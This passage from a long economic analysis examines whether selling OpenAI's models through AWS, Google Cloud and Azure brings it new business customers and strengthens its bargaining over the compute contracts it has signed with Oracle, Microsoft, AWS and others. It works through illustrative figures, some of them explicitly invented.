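| 2025 | $4.585 billion | 47% | About $2.2 billion |
| First half of 2026 | $16.286 billion | 48% | About $7.8 billion |

The figure for 2025 covers only Amazon and Google. The other two cover cloud marketplaces in general, so they may include Microsoft.

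The share of Anthropic's revenue that comes through clouds is probably higher among business customers. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that about $13.1 billion of the company's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay by usage. If nearly all cloud sales were to these businesses, clouds brought in about 60% of that revenue.

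Businesses like buying models through cloud providers, but they also buy directly. Anthropic earned billions from direct sales to businesses, and OpenAI's customers bought more from it directly than from Microsoft. In April, Dresser put business customers at about 40% of OpenAI's revenue, according to Particle News and Circlo. That share of the first quarter's $5.7 billion is about $2.3 billion, earned before AWS sold any of OpenAI's frontier models.

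Many companies also keep most of their systems on their own premises. Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, says about 85% of the world's IT spending is on premises (Millward, 2026, *Amazon Q3 Earnings*). These companies have less data in the cloud, so they have less reason to want their model next to it.

Committed spend helps to explain why a company that could buy directly might still prefer not to. Suppose the insurer has $5 million of committed spend left to use with AWS this year, and wants $2 million worth of AI models. (These figures are invented.) What it pays in total depends on how much of the $5 million it would use anyway:

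| Other AWS services it will buy | Total if it buys the models through AWS | Total if it buys the models directly | Extra cost of buying directly |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $3 million | $5 million | $7 million | $2 million |
| $4 million | $6 million | $7 million | $1 million |
| $5 million | $7 million | $7 million | $0 |

Before April 2026, an insurer that expected to buy only $3 million of other services could get Claude on Bedrock at no extra cost, or pay OpenAI $2 million. OpenAI's models would have had to be much better to justify that expense. Both companies' models are now on Bedrock, so OpenAI no longer has this disadvantage.

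When the contract comes up for renewal, some customers will commit to spending less, and the models will stop being free for them. Others will commit to more to cover their planned AI spending. They will then have to buy most of their models through AWS until the contract ends, and OpenAI can compete for that money only by selling its models on AWS.

Many large companies seem to strongly prefer buying through their cloud provider. The claim that they buy only this way is doubtful, and nobody has published how many do.

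### What Azure-only sales cost OpenAI

Dresser's memo is the most direct evidence that OpenAI was losing business, but it is weaker than the press coverage suggested. She wrote of "frankly staggering" demand 16 days before AWS opened its preview, so she can't have meant sales of frontier models on Bedrock. Quartz called it inbound demand, meaning that companies were approaching OpenAI, but many such inquiries never lead to a sale.

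She also had reasons to sound enthusiastic. She was new in the job and was telling her sales staff to turn AWS into a "scaled distribution channel", according to Axios' *OpenAI rips Anthropic, distances itself from Microsoft* (2026). The memo reached the press two weeks before Microsoft gave up its exclusivity, when a complaint about Microsoft may have helped in the negotiations.

Still, a sales chief who blames a partner for lost sales has probably heard the same complaint from customers. AWS's Matt Garman also described this demand from customers, though he too had models to sell.

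OpenAI was never limited to Azure's customers, since any AWS customer could sign a contract with OpenAI and send its requests over the internet. Limiting cloud sales to Azure therefore shut OpenAI out completely only where a company insisted on using its own cloud. But a company with committed cloud spend to use up would have paid extra to buy directly from OpenAI, and one with a slow purchasing department might have waited months for approval. OpenAI would have lost some of those sales too, because Claude was already in the AWS catalogue.

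Some companies chose Claude for reasons other than where it was sold, and many may have thought it wrote better code. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, was earning money at a rate of more than $2.5 billion a year by February 2026, according to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*. OpenAI could have lost that business even if it had sold its models through every cloud.

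On balance, OpenAI's absence from AWS and Google Cloud very likely cost it customers. The evidence doesn't support a number.

### Why Anthropic's 47% is no forecast for OpenAI

Anthropic's share isn't a reliable guide to what OpenAI will gain, because it doesn't separate new sales from existing sales that moved.

Suppose OpenAI's direct sales to businesses are worth $12 billion a year, which is 40% (Dresser's figure) of its 2026 revenue target of about $30 billion, and that sales through clouds then reach 47% of its business sales. If every direct customer stays and the cloud customers are all new, cloud sales add about $10.6 billion. If the cloud customers all moved from direct contracts, cloud sales add nothing to the total, even though their share is still 47%.

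Anthropic was tiny when it began selling through clouds and had nothing as well known as ChatGPT, so Amazon's and Google's salespeople could introduce it to companies that barely knew it. Most companies already know OpenAI, so a larger share of its cloud customers will probably be companies that already had a contract with it.

Amazon and Google own parts of Anthropic. Fortune (2026) reported that Amazon's stake was worth about $74 billion on paper in the spring of 2026. When a customer buys Claude through AWS, Amazon earns money on the sale and its stake in Anthropic may become more valuable. Amazon now has a similar reason to promote OpenAI, because it owns about 5% of the company. Google has no announced stake in OpenAI, and its own Gemini models compete with OpenAI's.

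Finally, Anthropic's accounting makes the clouds' share of its revenue look bigger. According to Futurum Group, Anthropic counts everything that customers pay through a cloud as revenue and records the provider's part as a sales and marketing expense. Of every $100 of Anthropic's revenue in 2025, $47 came through Amazon and Google. If they kept 25% of that (an invented figure), or about $12, Anthropic would have been left with $35 from the clouds and $53 from elsewhere. The clouds would then have supplied 40% of the money it kept, rather than 47%.

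### Sales that replace direct ones

Some companies that buy OpenAI's models through AWS would otherwise have bought them directly from OpenAI, which earns less from these customers than it would from direct sales. OpenAI can afford to lose quite a lot of revenue this way.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that OpenAI earns 50 cents from every dollar it sells directly, after paying its costs. Through a cloud it earns 30 cents, because the provider keeps 20. If *m* is the fraction of cloud sales that replace direct ones, then for each dollar sold through a cloud

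OpenAI's gain = $0.30 − (*m* × $0.50)

The gain is zero when *m* is 0.30 ÷ 0.50, or 60%. On $100 million of cloud sales:

| Cloud sales that replace direct ones | OpenAI's gain or loss |
| --- | --- |
| None | $30 million gain |
| 30% | $15 million gain |
| 60% | $0 |
| 80% | $10 million loss |
| All | $20 million loss |

OpenAI comes out ahead in this example even if more than half of its cloud sales are to customers it already had.

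The formula counts only customers who leave a direct contract. It matters a good deal where a customer comes from:

| What the insurer did before it bought through AWS | Effect on OpenAI of each dollar spent through AWS |
| --- | --- |
| Used no AI model | 30 cents gained |
| Used Claude or Gemini | 30 cents gained |
| Used OpenAI's models through Azure | Probably 30 cents gained |
| Bought directly from OpenAI | 20 cents lost |

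Since April, Microsoft has paid OpenAI no revenue share, so OpenAI apparently earns nothing when Microsoft sells OpenAI's models on Azure, unless the two companies have an unannounced arrangement. If the insurer moves from Azure to AWS, OpenAI starts to earn money from it, though OpenAI's models have no more users than before.

A direct customer might also spend more after moving. If the insurer had been buying $1 million worth of models from OpenAI and then bought $2 million worth through AWS to use up its spending commitment, OpenAI's earnings would rise from $500,000 to $600,000.

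However, the customers with the most reason to buy through a cloud provider are large companies with unused spending commitments, and many of them already buy from OpenAI. The saving that might persuade an AWS customer to try OpenAI is just as attractive to a company that already pays OpenAI directly. Some of these companies will keep buying directly because they have negotiated discounts, or because OpenAI often releases new functions to direct customers first. The number that have switched isn't public, and this is the largest gap in the case for OpenAI's strategy.

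### What the provider keeps

Cloud providers usually take a cut of sales, but AWS, Google and OpenAI haven't disclosed theirs.

Anthropic's accounts show that a model maker can sell heavily through clouds and still make money. Clouds brought in 48% of its revenue in the first half of 2026, and it made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter, Rijo reported. That was the only profitable quarter in the filing, and Anthropic had an operating loss of $693 million for the half-year. But the losses came from research and other spending. Serving customers cost $2.4 billion in those six months, according to Kahn, or about 15 cents for each dollar of revenue.

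Other estimates of that cost are much higher. Before the filing was public, PitchBook (2026) inferred from computing data that Anthropic kept about 44 cents of each dollar of revenue in the second quarter after the cost of serving customers. The filing's figures imply about 85 cents for the half-year. The two estimates probably count different costs.

OpenAI's costs will differ from Anthropic's, but the range is useful for checking how much the 60% in the example depends on the numbers chosen:

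| Kept from $1 sold directly | Provider's cut (invented) | Kept from $1 sold through a cloud | OpenAI gains unless cloud sales replace direct ones by more than |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 85 cents | 20 cents | 65 cents | 76% |
| 44 cents | 20 cents | 24 cents | 55% |
| 44 cents | 35 cents | 9 cents | 20% |

With a cut of 20 cents, the strategy survives a lot of moved customers under either estimate. It becomes risky only if serving customers is expensive and the provider also takes a large cut. (OpenAI owes Microsoft a revenue share as well, which lowers what it keeps from direct and cloud sales alike.)

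The cloud provider's cut also pays for work that OpenAI would otherwise do. The provider's salespeople may find the customer, its existing contract with the customer covers security and liability, and it sends the bill. It therefore makes sense that Anthropic records its providers' cut as a sales and marketing expense. If OpenAI saves 5 cents on its own sales staff for each dollar sold through AWS, a 20-cent cut has a net cost of 15 cents.

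It is therefore likely that a typical sale through AWS is profitable for OpenAI, though less profitable than a direct one.

### The figures published so far

OpenAI's models had been generally available on AWS for almost five months when the Google deal became public. Fried pointed out that day that neither OpenAI nor Amazon had said how much business this had brought in. The silence may be a bad sign, since companies like to publish good numbers, but OpenAI is preparing for a stock market listing and its lawyers may well have told it to say little.

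Amazon reported its third-quarter results eight days later. AWS's sales rose 39% to $46.0 billion, according to Newsroom America's *Amazon Posts Record 13.9% Operating Margin as AWS Sales Jump 39%* (2026). This was the first full quarter with OpenAI's models on general sale, but the total is far too large to reveal their effect. AWS's quarterly sales were about $13 billion higher than a year earlier, so $500 million in sales of OpenAI's models would account for only 4% of the increase. AWS's sales also include the computing that OpenAI buys.

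The figures for Bedrock are more relevant. Millward reported that Jassy told investors the number of tokens Bedrock processed had grown nearly 17-fold in a year, and that spending on it by Fortune 500 companies had grown nearly sevenfold. These figures show that demand for models in a cloud catalogue is growing very fast, but they cover every model on Bedrock, including Claude, which has been there much longer than OpenAI's models.

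Microsoft's results are even less useful for answering the question, because most of the revenue it gets from OpenAI is for computing. Alphabet's third quarter ended three weeks before the Google deal was announced, so its results for that quarter can't include any sales under the deal.

Dresser expected business revenue to match consumer revenue by the end of 2026, Particle News reported, and outsiders may eventually be able to check whether it did. To get from 40% of the total to half, business revenue would have to grow by 50% if consumer revenue stayed flat, and by more if it grew. Reaching the target would show that OpenAI is winning business customers, but not that AWS brought them, since OpenAI also sells Codex and ChatGPT directly to companies.

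OpenAI's prospectus may have better figures, but the company has so far filed only a confidential draft. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, expects the listing next year. If OpenAI follows Anthropic's example, the public version will give the share of revenue that comes through clouds. To settle whether the clouds bring in new business customers, it would also need to give the number of customers buying through them who had no earlier contract with OpenAI.

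### When every cloud sells every leading model

The most serious objection to the strategy is that even if the insurer becomes a new and profitable customer through AWS, OpenAI may struggle to keep it.

InvestmentNews' *Anthropic files for IPO as AI giant nears $1T valuation* noted that Claude is on AWS, Google Cloud and Azure, so the insurer can find Claude almost anywhere it finds OpenAI's models. It can buy both with the same committed spend and on the same invoice. If Claude becomes slightly better or cheaper, the insurer can test it on last month's claims and switch, while keeping its records, permissions and contract with AWS. OpenAI would then lose the insurer as a customer, and may never have dealt with it directly.

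The objection implies that if customers can switch this easily, OpenAI and Anthropic have to keep undercutting each other's prices, and most of the profit goes to the company that customers would find hard to leave. The analyst Mike Leone expects something similar. He told Fried that once every cloud has the top models, the advantage goes to whoever best handles a company's data, governance and costs.

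Jassy agrees about the models. He said that within two to three years, six to eight of them could each be good enough for at least 95% of the work, and that most customers will use several, often in the same application. Amazon sells all of them, so he has an interest in this being true. But the contracts fit his description. Kahn reported that much of Anthropic's revenue comes from customers that can reduce their use or leave with little or no notice.

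Some evidence suggests that customers are already choosing this way. Anthropic's revenue grew by 144% from the first quarter of 2026 to the second, but by only 45% in the third, to $16.8 billion. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes much of the slowdown to unpopular Claude models, concerns about how Anthropic retains data, and the strength of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Astra can't explain much, because OpenAI released it on 3 September, less than four weeks before the quarter ended. Mowshowitz also mentions claims that customers use less AI in the summer. Anthropic's revenue still rose by more than $5 billion, so this looks more like new spending going elsewhere than customers leaving.

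Easy switching also helps late arrivals, such as OpenAI on AWS. Claude was on Bedrock for years before OpenAI's frontier models, and companies there have built their software around it. If those companies can change models in an afternoon, OpenAI has more to gain on AWS than to lose. Staying off AWS wouldn't have protected OpenAI either, because companies there could already compare Claude with other models, but not with OpenAI's.

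Switching models also takes more work than changing a name in a request. The insurer's developers may have spent months adjusting their instructions to how one model processes claims, and a different model will make different mistakes. Fixing these might take a few days for simple summaries, but for agents that handle claims from start to finish, the insurer would have to test every step again. Some of that difficulty protects AWS rather than OpenAI, because an agent's stored history and permissions are on Bedrock.

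Model makers can try to keep customers with contracts. Anthropic has been offering businesses lower token prices if they agree to minimum spending over several years, with no right to cancel. By June 2026, its customers had committed to about $10.8 billion of future purchases, according to Kahn. That is less than Anthropic's revenue in the second quarter alone, so most of its business still depends on customers choosing it again each month.

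The version of Claude that Anthropic runs itself on Google Cloud is a more interesting answer. It separates the bill from the service:

| | Bought directly from the model maker | Claude run by Anthropic, bought through Google Cloud | OpenAI's models on AWS |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who sends the bill | The model maker | Google | AWS |
| Who processes the requests | The model maker | Anthropic | AWS |
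| Counts towards committed spend | No | Yes | Yes |

The insurer has the convenience of paying through Google but still deals with Anthropic every day. Anthropic can see how much the insurer uses Claude and where it has trouble, and can presumably offer new features without waiting for Google to build them. This should make the insurer less likely to leave, though it can still switch to Gemini, which it can buy with the same committed spend.

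OpenAI has accepted the opposite arrangement on AWS, where customers needn't share their data with OpenAI. This probably wins it some cautious customers, but it knows much less about them than AWS does. It could let each customer choose between the two arrangements, as Anthropic does on Google Cloud.

Price competition would change the earlier sums more than losing a few customers would. In the earlier example, OpenAI earned 50 cents from a dollar sold directly and 30 cents from a dollar sold through a cloud. If competition forced it to cut prices by 20% while its costs stayed the same, the same work would bring in 80 cents, and the provider's cut would fall from 20 cents to 16. OpenAI would then earn 30 cents directly and 14 cents through a cloud. Selling through clouds would reduce OpenAI's total earnings once more than 47% of those sales replaced direct ones, compared with 60% before the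 price cut. OpenAI did launch GPT-6.2 Astra at a price 20% below GPT-6 Astra's, but the newer model may well be cheaper to run.

The objection therefore applies more to OpenAI's profits than to its number of customers. OpenAI will most likely gain business customers by selling on AWS, and gain more once Google's preview ends. How much each customer is worth depends on whether OpenAI's models stay good enough that companies would mind losing them.

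## Whether it strengthens OpenAI against its computing suppliers

Selling through Azure, AWS and Google Cloud might also help OpenAI when it buys computing from them. Each provider earns money from OpenAI's models, or soon will, which gives it a reason to keep OpenAI as a partner. If OpenAI can also move its computing between them, the three should compete for its orders and offer it better terms.

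But OpenAI has already ordered an enormous amount of computing, nearly all of it before the company was free to sell through every cloud.

### What a rival offer is worth

An outside option is the best alternative a party has if a negotiation fails. A buyer with a good one can get a lower price without using it.

Suppose OpenAI is negotiating over a unit of computing, such as an hour on a powerful chip. (All the prices in this example are invented.) The unit costs the supplier $6 to provide, and OpenAI's only alternative would cost it $10. Any price in between leaves both companies better off than no deal. If they split the $4 difference evenly, OpenAI pays $8:

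price = (lowest price the supplier would accept + cost of OpenAI's alternative) ÷ 2

Now a rival offers the same unit for $8. OpenAI won't pay the first supplier more than that, so OpenAI and the supplier have only $2 to split, and the price falls to $7. The rival's offer saves OpenAI $1 a unit even though OpenAI doesn't accept it.

It saves that dollar only where the price is still open. If fixed contracts at $8 already cover 80% of its needs, its average price is

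(0.8 × $8) + (0.2 × $7) = $7.80

The rival offer has lowered the average by only 20 cents.

Suppliers have outside options too. If Anthropic would pay the first supplier $9, that supplier won't accept less from OpenAI:

| Situation | Lowest price the supplier would accept | Cost of OpenAI's alternative | Price |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No rival supplier | $6 | $10 | $8 |
| A rival supplier offers $8 | $6 | $8 | $7 |
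| No rival supplier, but another buyer would pay $9 | $9 | $10 | $9.50 |

### What OpenAI has already agreed to buy

OpenAI had signed compute agreements worth $730.4 billion by mid-November 2026, according to AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026), a post in an AI stock newsletter. The companies give the size of some agreements in gigawatts of electrical power instead of dollars. One gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor.

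| Supplier | Size | Length | Chips |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Oracle | About $300 billion | Five years | Mainly Nvidia |
| Microsoft Azure | $250 billion | Not disclosed | Mix not disclosed |
| AWS | $38 billion, plus $100 billion added in February 2026 | Eight years for the addition | Includes about 2 gigawatts of Amazon's Trainium |
| CoreWeave and Cerebras | $42.4 billion together | Varies by contract | Nvidia at CoreWeave, Cerebras's own at Cerebras |
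| TensorWave | 457 megawatts | Six years | AMD's MI455X |
| Google Cloud | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |

*Oracle (NYSE: ORCL) Moves To Silence Funding Doubts* (Scott, 2026) gives the length of the Oracle contract as five years. AIStockWire's $730.4 billion total doesn't include the newest agreement, with TensorWave, because *TensorWave OpenAI deal* (Dina, 2026) reported it two days after AIStockWire published the total. The total also seems to leave out Google, because the other suppliers' amounts already add up to $730.4 billion.

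It is hard to tell how firm these orders are. The Azure order is the best documented because it is included in Microsoft's backlog, the revenue that customers have contracted for but Microsoft hasn't yet earned. Microsoft could hardly have included the order if it were only a target. The backlog rose from $392 billion at the end of September 2025 to $625 billion three months later, according to Microsoft's *Earnings Release FY26 Q4*. OpenAI's order was the main reason, although Anthropic had also placed a large one.

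OpenAI described the 2 gigawatts of Trainium from AWS as a commitment. But AIStockWire's total counts contracts at face value and includes amounts that are only upper limits, so OpenAI may spend less than that.

It is also unclear whether OpenAI could cancel its contracts with Azure, AWS and Oracle, which total $688 billion. AIStockWire found no public cancellation terms for any of them. OpenAI can partly cancel its contracts with CoreWeave and Cerebras.

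Anthropic's contracts are an example of such terms. Its stock market filings list $441.7 billion of non-cancelable orders, including minimum-spend deals with Google, Amazon and Microsoft, under which Anthropic pays whether or not it uses the computing. It can leave those three deals if the supplier seriously breaches the contract and doesn't fix the breach. OpenAI's terms may well be similar, since suppliers that borrow to build data centres need to know that the customer will pay.

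OpenAI's orders are very large compared with its income. The Oracle contract alone averages $60 billion a year, twice OpenAI's 2026 revenue target. With this much on order, OpenAI probably has fairly little computing left to buy at a freely negotiated price over the next few years. The share under contract isn't public, but the 80% in the example could easily be too low.

### Freedom to buy came before freedom to sell

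If wider sales had won OpenAI better terms for computing, the sales agreements should have come first. Mostly they came later:

| Date | Buying computing | Selling models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| January 2025 | Microsoft gives up its exclusive right to supply new capacity | Azure is the only cloud seller |
| May 2025 | OpenAI signs with Google Cloud | No change |
| October 2025 | Microsoft's right of first refusal ends; OpenAI orders $250 billion of Azure services | API sales stay exclusive to Azure |
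| February 2026 | OpenAI adds $100 billion to its AWS order | AWS gets the right to distribute Frontier |
| April 2026 | No change | OpenAI may sell all its products through any cloud |
| October 2026 | No new order announced with the sales deal | Google Cloud joins |
| November 2026 | OpenAI signs with TensorWave | No change |

OpenAI's contracts with Azure, AWS and Oracle make up 94% of the value in AIStockWire's count. OpenAI signed them before the April amendment, so the freedom it gained in April can't explain their terms.

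In October 2025, OpenAI agreed to spend $250 billion with Microsoft, and the same agreement ended Microsoft's right of first refusal. OpenAI seems to have made this commitment in exchange for the freedom to buy computing elsewhere, but it also left OpenAI with less computing to buy from other suppliers.

The AWS expansion of February 2026 is a partial exception, because OpenAI agreed to it on the same day as Amazon's sales rights and investment. OpenAI said the agreement would lower its costs. The sales rights may have helped OpenAI get a better price or a larger investment, but outsiders can't tell which concession was exchanged for which, because the companies agreed on everything together. Amazon also had leverage over OpenAI until July, because $35 billion of its investment was conditional and Amazon hadn't yet paid all of that amount.

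TensorWave is the only new supplier here that OpenAI signed after April, and it has no announced role in selling OpenAI's models. OpenAI can evidently reach a deal with a supplier without offering it those sales.

OpenAI's freedom to sell everywhere could still affect its future contracts. It has had that freedom for only about seven months, and large compute agreements take a long time to negotiate.

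### What changed in April

The April amendment improved OpenAI's outside options in one way, by letting it serve API requests from any provider that has suitable machines. Until then, those requests had to run on Azure, even if Oracle or Google would have charged less.

OpenAI may not save much by moving API work yet, because it still has committed cloud spending to use up. Suppose it has promised Microsoft $30 billion for a year (an invented figure) and its products use $28 billion worth. If it moves $3 billion of API work to a provider that charges $2.5 billion, it still owes Microsoft the full $30 billion, so its total bill rises to $32.5 billion. The cheaper offer would save money only once OpenAI's needs exceed its commitment.

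The argument also depends on providers giving OpenAI better prices for computing to protect their income from selling its models. That income is probably small compared with what OpenAI pays them. For example, suppose AWS sells $2 billion of OpenAI's models a year and keeps 20%, or $400 million. OpenAI's $100 billion addition to its AWS contract averages $12.5 billion a year, so a 5% discount on it would cost AWS $625 million a year. If OpenAI threatened to withdraw its models unless it got the discount, AWS would lose less by refusing, and OpenAI would lose $1.6 billion of annual revenue if it carried out the threat.

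AWS might stand to lose more than its cut, since customers who come for a model often buy other services. Microsoft (2026) told investors in January that the vast majority of Foundry customers use additional Azure products. If OpenAI withdrew its models and AWS also lost $500 million of profit on storage and databases, AWS would be better off granting the discount. But carrying out the threat would still be expensive for OpenAI, and AWS could offer those customers Claude instead.

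### Moving between Nvidia chips, Trainium and TPUs

A rival's low price is useful to OpenAI only if its models run well on the rival's chips. Most AI developers built their software for Nvidia's. Amazon designs Trainium, Google designs chips called TPUs, and Microsoft designs Maia. To move a model from one kind to another, engineers have to do roughly the following:

1. They rewrite the small programs, called kernels, that do the heaviest arithmetic. A kernel written for Nvidia chips won't run on Trainium.
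2. They divide the model among the new chips, which have different amounts of memory and different connections between them.
3. They check the results. Chips can round numbers differently, and tiny differences can build up over a long answer or a training run that lasts months.
4. They tune the whole system for speed.

The last step can make a big difference to the cost. Microsoft said in January that it had got 50% more work out of the systems that run OpenAI's models for its Copilot products, though some of this may have come from newer hardware. Suppose OpenAI pays $8 an hour for chips that it has tuned to get a similar gain. An hour's work on those chips would take 1.5 hours on otherwise equal chips that it hasn't tuned, so switching would save money only if the untuned chips cost less than $5.33 an hour. OpenAI could tune those chips too, but this would keep some of its best engineers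 busy for months.

Nobody has published what such a move would cost OpenAI. Inference is probably much easier to move than training. OpenAI can try the new chips on a small share of requests and switch back if something goes wrong, while a fault in a training run might not show up for weeks.

Rewriting software for different chips should get easier as OpenAI gains experience with them. Microsoft (2026) said in July that its Maia 200 chip was running OpenAI's models. OpenAI has also ordered Trainium, AMD and Cerebras chips, so it has presumably done much of the rewriting already or will have to soon.

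OpenAI's choice of chips also affects which suppliers it can bargain with. Azure, Oracle and CoreWeave all rent out Nvidia chips, so OpenAI can move between them without rewriting much code. Trainium is an alternative to Nvidia's chips, but OpenAI rents it from AWS. If OpenAI tunes its models for 2 gigawatts of Trainium, it will depend less on Nvidia and more on Amazon.

OpenAI has also committed to chips well before it can test their performance at scale. The AWS order covers Trainium3 and its successor Trainium4, which Amazon expects to start delivering in 2027. The companies promise faster arithmetic and more memory.

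### Too few chips for everyone

Suppliers compete hardest for a customer when they have idle machines, and in 2026 they had very few. According to *甲骨文电话会*, 龙's report for a Chinese financial news site, co-chief executive Clay Magouyrk said on Oracle's September earnings call that 97.9% of the company's graphics processors (GPUs), which do most AI work, were in use. Oracle had renewed or resold every GPU contract that expired that quarter for 20% more than the original price, although most of the chips were at least four years old.

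In the earlier example, this removes most of OpenAI's advantage. If OpenAI didn't renew an $8 contract, the supplier could get $9.60 from another customer. OpenAI's alternative costs $10, so splitting the difference evenly gives a price of $9.80. A rival supplier is unlikely to offer $8, since it could also get $9.60 elsewhere.

Microsoft was also short of capacity, and said in January that demand exceeded supply. According to The Decoder's *Nearly half of Microsoft's commercial contract backlog is tied to OpenAI*, Microsoft allocated GPUs first to its own products, such as Copilot, then to its researchers, and only then to Azure's customers. OpenAI's contract presumably guarantees it some capacity, but if it asked for more, it might have to wait behind Microsoft's products and researchers.

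Wheatley (2026) reported in *Microsoft's stock rises on solid earnings and revenue beat* that Azure's revenue grew by 48% to $33.17 billion in the quarter to September, although some outside providers delivered late. Microsoft spent $45.2 billion on capital investment in those three months, up from $37.5 billion in the last quarter of 2025.

Anthropic wants the same machines as OpenAI. AIStockWire puts Anthropic's signed orders at $671.5 billion, not far below OpenAI's. About $110 billion of that is with Amazon, so Amazon can turn to Anthropic if OpenAI asks for too much.

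Local opposition may keep capacity scarce. In November 2026, US voters approved dozens of ballot measures to limit AI data centres, and the Democrats won both houses of Congress after campaigning for curbs on construction, according to *OpenAI makes new data center commitments, AI policy recommendations* (Deutscher, 2026). Two days after the election, OpenAI repeated a promise to pay for all the electricity and grid upgrades its data centres need. It also said it would cut their power use when demand on the grid is high, and protect other electricity users financially if it delayed or cancelled a project. These commitments could make new sites easier to approve but more expensive. Owners of finished data centres can charge more if new ones are expensive or slow to build.

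OpenAI's fixed contracts look better in such a market. If the going price rises from $8 to $9.60, a contract at $8 saves it $1.60 a unit. OpenAI could probably get out of that contract quite easily, because the supplier could resell the capacity for more, but OpenAI would have no reason to leave. If the price fell to $6.50, OpenAI would want to leave, but the supplier would hold it to the contract.

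The shortage may ease. Microsoft says it is on track to roughly double its capacity in two years. Oracle delivered 850 megawatts in the quarter to August, almost three times as much as in the previous quarter. Providers with spare machines would have more reason to compete for OpenAI's business.

### How much Microsoft and Oracle need OpenAI

Some analysts think OpenAI already has the stronger bargaining position, at least with Microsoft. The Next Platform's *Microsoft Is More Dependent On OpenAI Than The Converse* (2026) bases its case on Microsoft's $625 billion backlog, of which OpenAI accounted for about 45%, or $281.3 billion, in January. Corden (2026), in *"Around 70%" of Microsoft's AI business still depends ENTIRELY on OpenAI*, made a similar point about current sales and called the concentration unhealthy.

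Measured by its backlog, Microsoft has become less dependent since January. It didn't publish OpenAI's share of the backlog in July, but its other figures make a rough estimate possible. The whole backlog had grown from $368 billion to $678 billion in a year, and the part without OpenAI had grown by 25%. If OpenAI had no orders in the earlier total, everyone else's rose to $460 billion, which leaves $218 billion for OpenAI:

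| OpenAI's part of the backlog in June 2025 | Other customers' part in June 2026 | OpenAI's part in June 2026 | OpenAI's share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $0 | $460 billion | $218 billion | 32% |
| $30 billion | $423 billion | $255 billion | 38% |

Microsoft's January figures imply that OpenAI had about $30 billion of orders at the end of 2024, so the second row is probably closer. All the backlog's growth between March and June came from customers other than the leading AI developers. The backlog then stayed almost level, at $677 billion at the end of September, according to Microsoft's *FY27 Q1* earnings release.

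Microsoft's current revenue, however, now depends more on OpenAI. OpenAI accounted for about 7% of it in the year to June and 11% in the following quarter, when it brought in the $10 billion that Bishop reported. If about $1.5 billion of that was OpenAI's revenue share, the remaining $8.5 billion equaled about a quarter of Azure's revenue. Losing that would hurt Microsoft badly, but 89% of its revenue comes from other customers. It could survive without OpenAI much more easily than OpenAI could replace $8.5 billion of computing a quarter while every provider has almost no spare capacity.

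OpenAI's unpaid bills to Microsoft rose from $6 billion at the end of June to $7.2 billion at the end of September, according to dasTECHNO's *Microsoft Quartalszahlen* (2026). The September total is about two months' worth of business, so the debt may only reflect larger orders and normal payment terms.

Oracle depends on OpenAI far more. It expects revenue of at least $90 billion in its current financial year, and the OpenAI contract is worth more than three times that. Oracle must have other buyers for its AI computing, because it said it had signed more than $30 billion of new AI contracts in the quarter to August alone. But AIStockWire lists no others, and no customer Oracle has named is nearly as large a buyer as OpenAI.

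This dependence gives OpenAI only limited power over prices. Oracle can resell a few thousand old GPUs at a premium, but it could hardly find new customers quickly for $60 billion of computing a year, so it would be in serious trouble if OpenAI abandoned the whole contract. But OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra at Oracle's data centre in Abilene, Texas, and would have nowhere to move that work at short notice. Neither company is likely to risk losing the contract over a few per cent on the price.

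The size of the contract would matter more if OpenAI ran short of money. Oracle would then probably accept later or lower payments, because otherwise it would have empty buildings and loans to repay. OpenAI would have this leverage even if no cloud provider sold its models.

Microsoft and Amazon also have a reason to limit what they charge OpenAI because they own part of it. If every extra dollar of cost lowered OpenAI's value by a dollar, each dollar Microsoft added to its price would reduce the value of its shares by about 25 cents. Amazon would lose about 5 cents on the same increase. Both would still gain much more than they lost. These stakes come from investments, so wider sales don't explain them either.

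### Raising money in the autumn of 2026

Companies that build data centres spend money years before they earn it back, so they rely on lenders and shareholders. Shares tied to AI fell sharply in the autumn of 2026. A company whose share price falls has to sell more shares to raise the same amount, and lenders may start to ask whether its customers can pay.

In November, Oracle raised $20 billion by borrowing and selling shares. On the 20th, it announced that it had all the money it needed for its OpenAI contract and that any reports to the contrary were "incorrect and wrong" (Dina, 2026, *Oracle says its OpenAI contract is fully funded after its $20bn raise*). It didn't say which reports it meant. Oracle's shares rose by as much as 3.3% after the announcement.

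Oracle raised $20 billion, so lenders and investors had not turned away from data centres altogether. But companies don't usually deny reports before anyone has published them, so the doubts must have worried Oracle. Some of its funding is vendor financing, in which its equipment suppliers lend it money or wait for payment. It doesn't expect to bring in more cash than it spends until the second half of its 2028 financial year. Until then, it needs OpenAI to pay on time and its building costs to stay close to plan.

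Oracle also said in September that its new AI contracts needed no extra funding from Oracle, because customers would pay in advance or bring their own chips. A supplier can ask for such terms only when buyers have few alternatives.

The effect on OpenAI's bargaining position depends on whether a data centre already exists. An owner with a finished building and loans to repay badly needs a tenant, which helps buyers such as OpenAI. But a small company that wants to build a new data centre may not be able to raise the money, which would leave OpenAI with one fewer competing offer. The TensorWave deal shows that, in November, smaller suppliers could still win large orders.

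Investors' worries about OpenAI also make its orders less attractive to a supplier. Microsoft lost $440 billion of market value in January 2026, and *Microsoft's $440 billion wipeout, and investors angry about OpenAI's debt, explained* (Roytburg, 2026) links the loss partly to the company's exposure to OpenAI. Since then, Microsoft has made a point of reporting how fast it grows without OpenAI. If a bank and OpenAI offered Microsoft the same price for the same machines, it might well prefer the bank.

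OpenAI will have the most to gain from rival offers when its large contracts come up for renewal. The AWS addition runs into 2034, but the Oracle contract lasts only five years. By the time the Oracle contract ends, OpenAI's models should run well on several makers' chips, and it can already serve its API from any cloud. Unless Oracle has other buyers waiting, OpenAI would be in a much better position than in early 2025, when it had to go through Microsoft for any new capacity.
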